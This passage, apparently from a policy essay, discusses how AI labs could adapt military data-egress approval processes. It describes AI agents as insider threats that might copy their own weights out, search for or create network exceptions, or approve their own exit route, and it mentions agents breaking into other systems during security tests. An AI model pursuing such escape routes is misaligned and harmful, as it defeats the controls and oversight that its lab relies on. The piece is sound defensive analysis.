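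A lab also needs faster approval than the military does, because its researchers may change their tools and experiments every week and could not work under a process that takes months. If approval is too slow, they may copy data to a less protected system, much as military staff carry disks when they have no guard. The Pentagon's shorter procedure for adding customers to a shared system may be a better model than its full review. A lab could approve a standard type of flow once, with a fixed format and a small limit, and let teams join it the same day as long as the total stays within budget.

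The military rules also assume that the people and programs inside a network are mostly trying to follow them, which may not be true of a lab's own AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Thiergart and colleagues treat models that might try to copy themselves out as a form of insider threat. They expect many defenses against states to work against such models too, but their first draft includes none designed specifically for the models. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organizations' systems during security tests.

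An agent with access to several internal systems could search for usable exceptions much faster than a person could. It might also create them if its work includes changing network settings. In 2025 Anthropic said it was using Claude to help review routine changes to its code, especially in less sensitive files. If a lab did the same for its egress rules, a model could approve a route out of the network that holds its own weights. A person should therefore approve every new exception, and the hard limit on the total should be in hardware that no agent can reconfigure.
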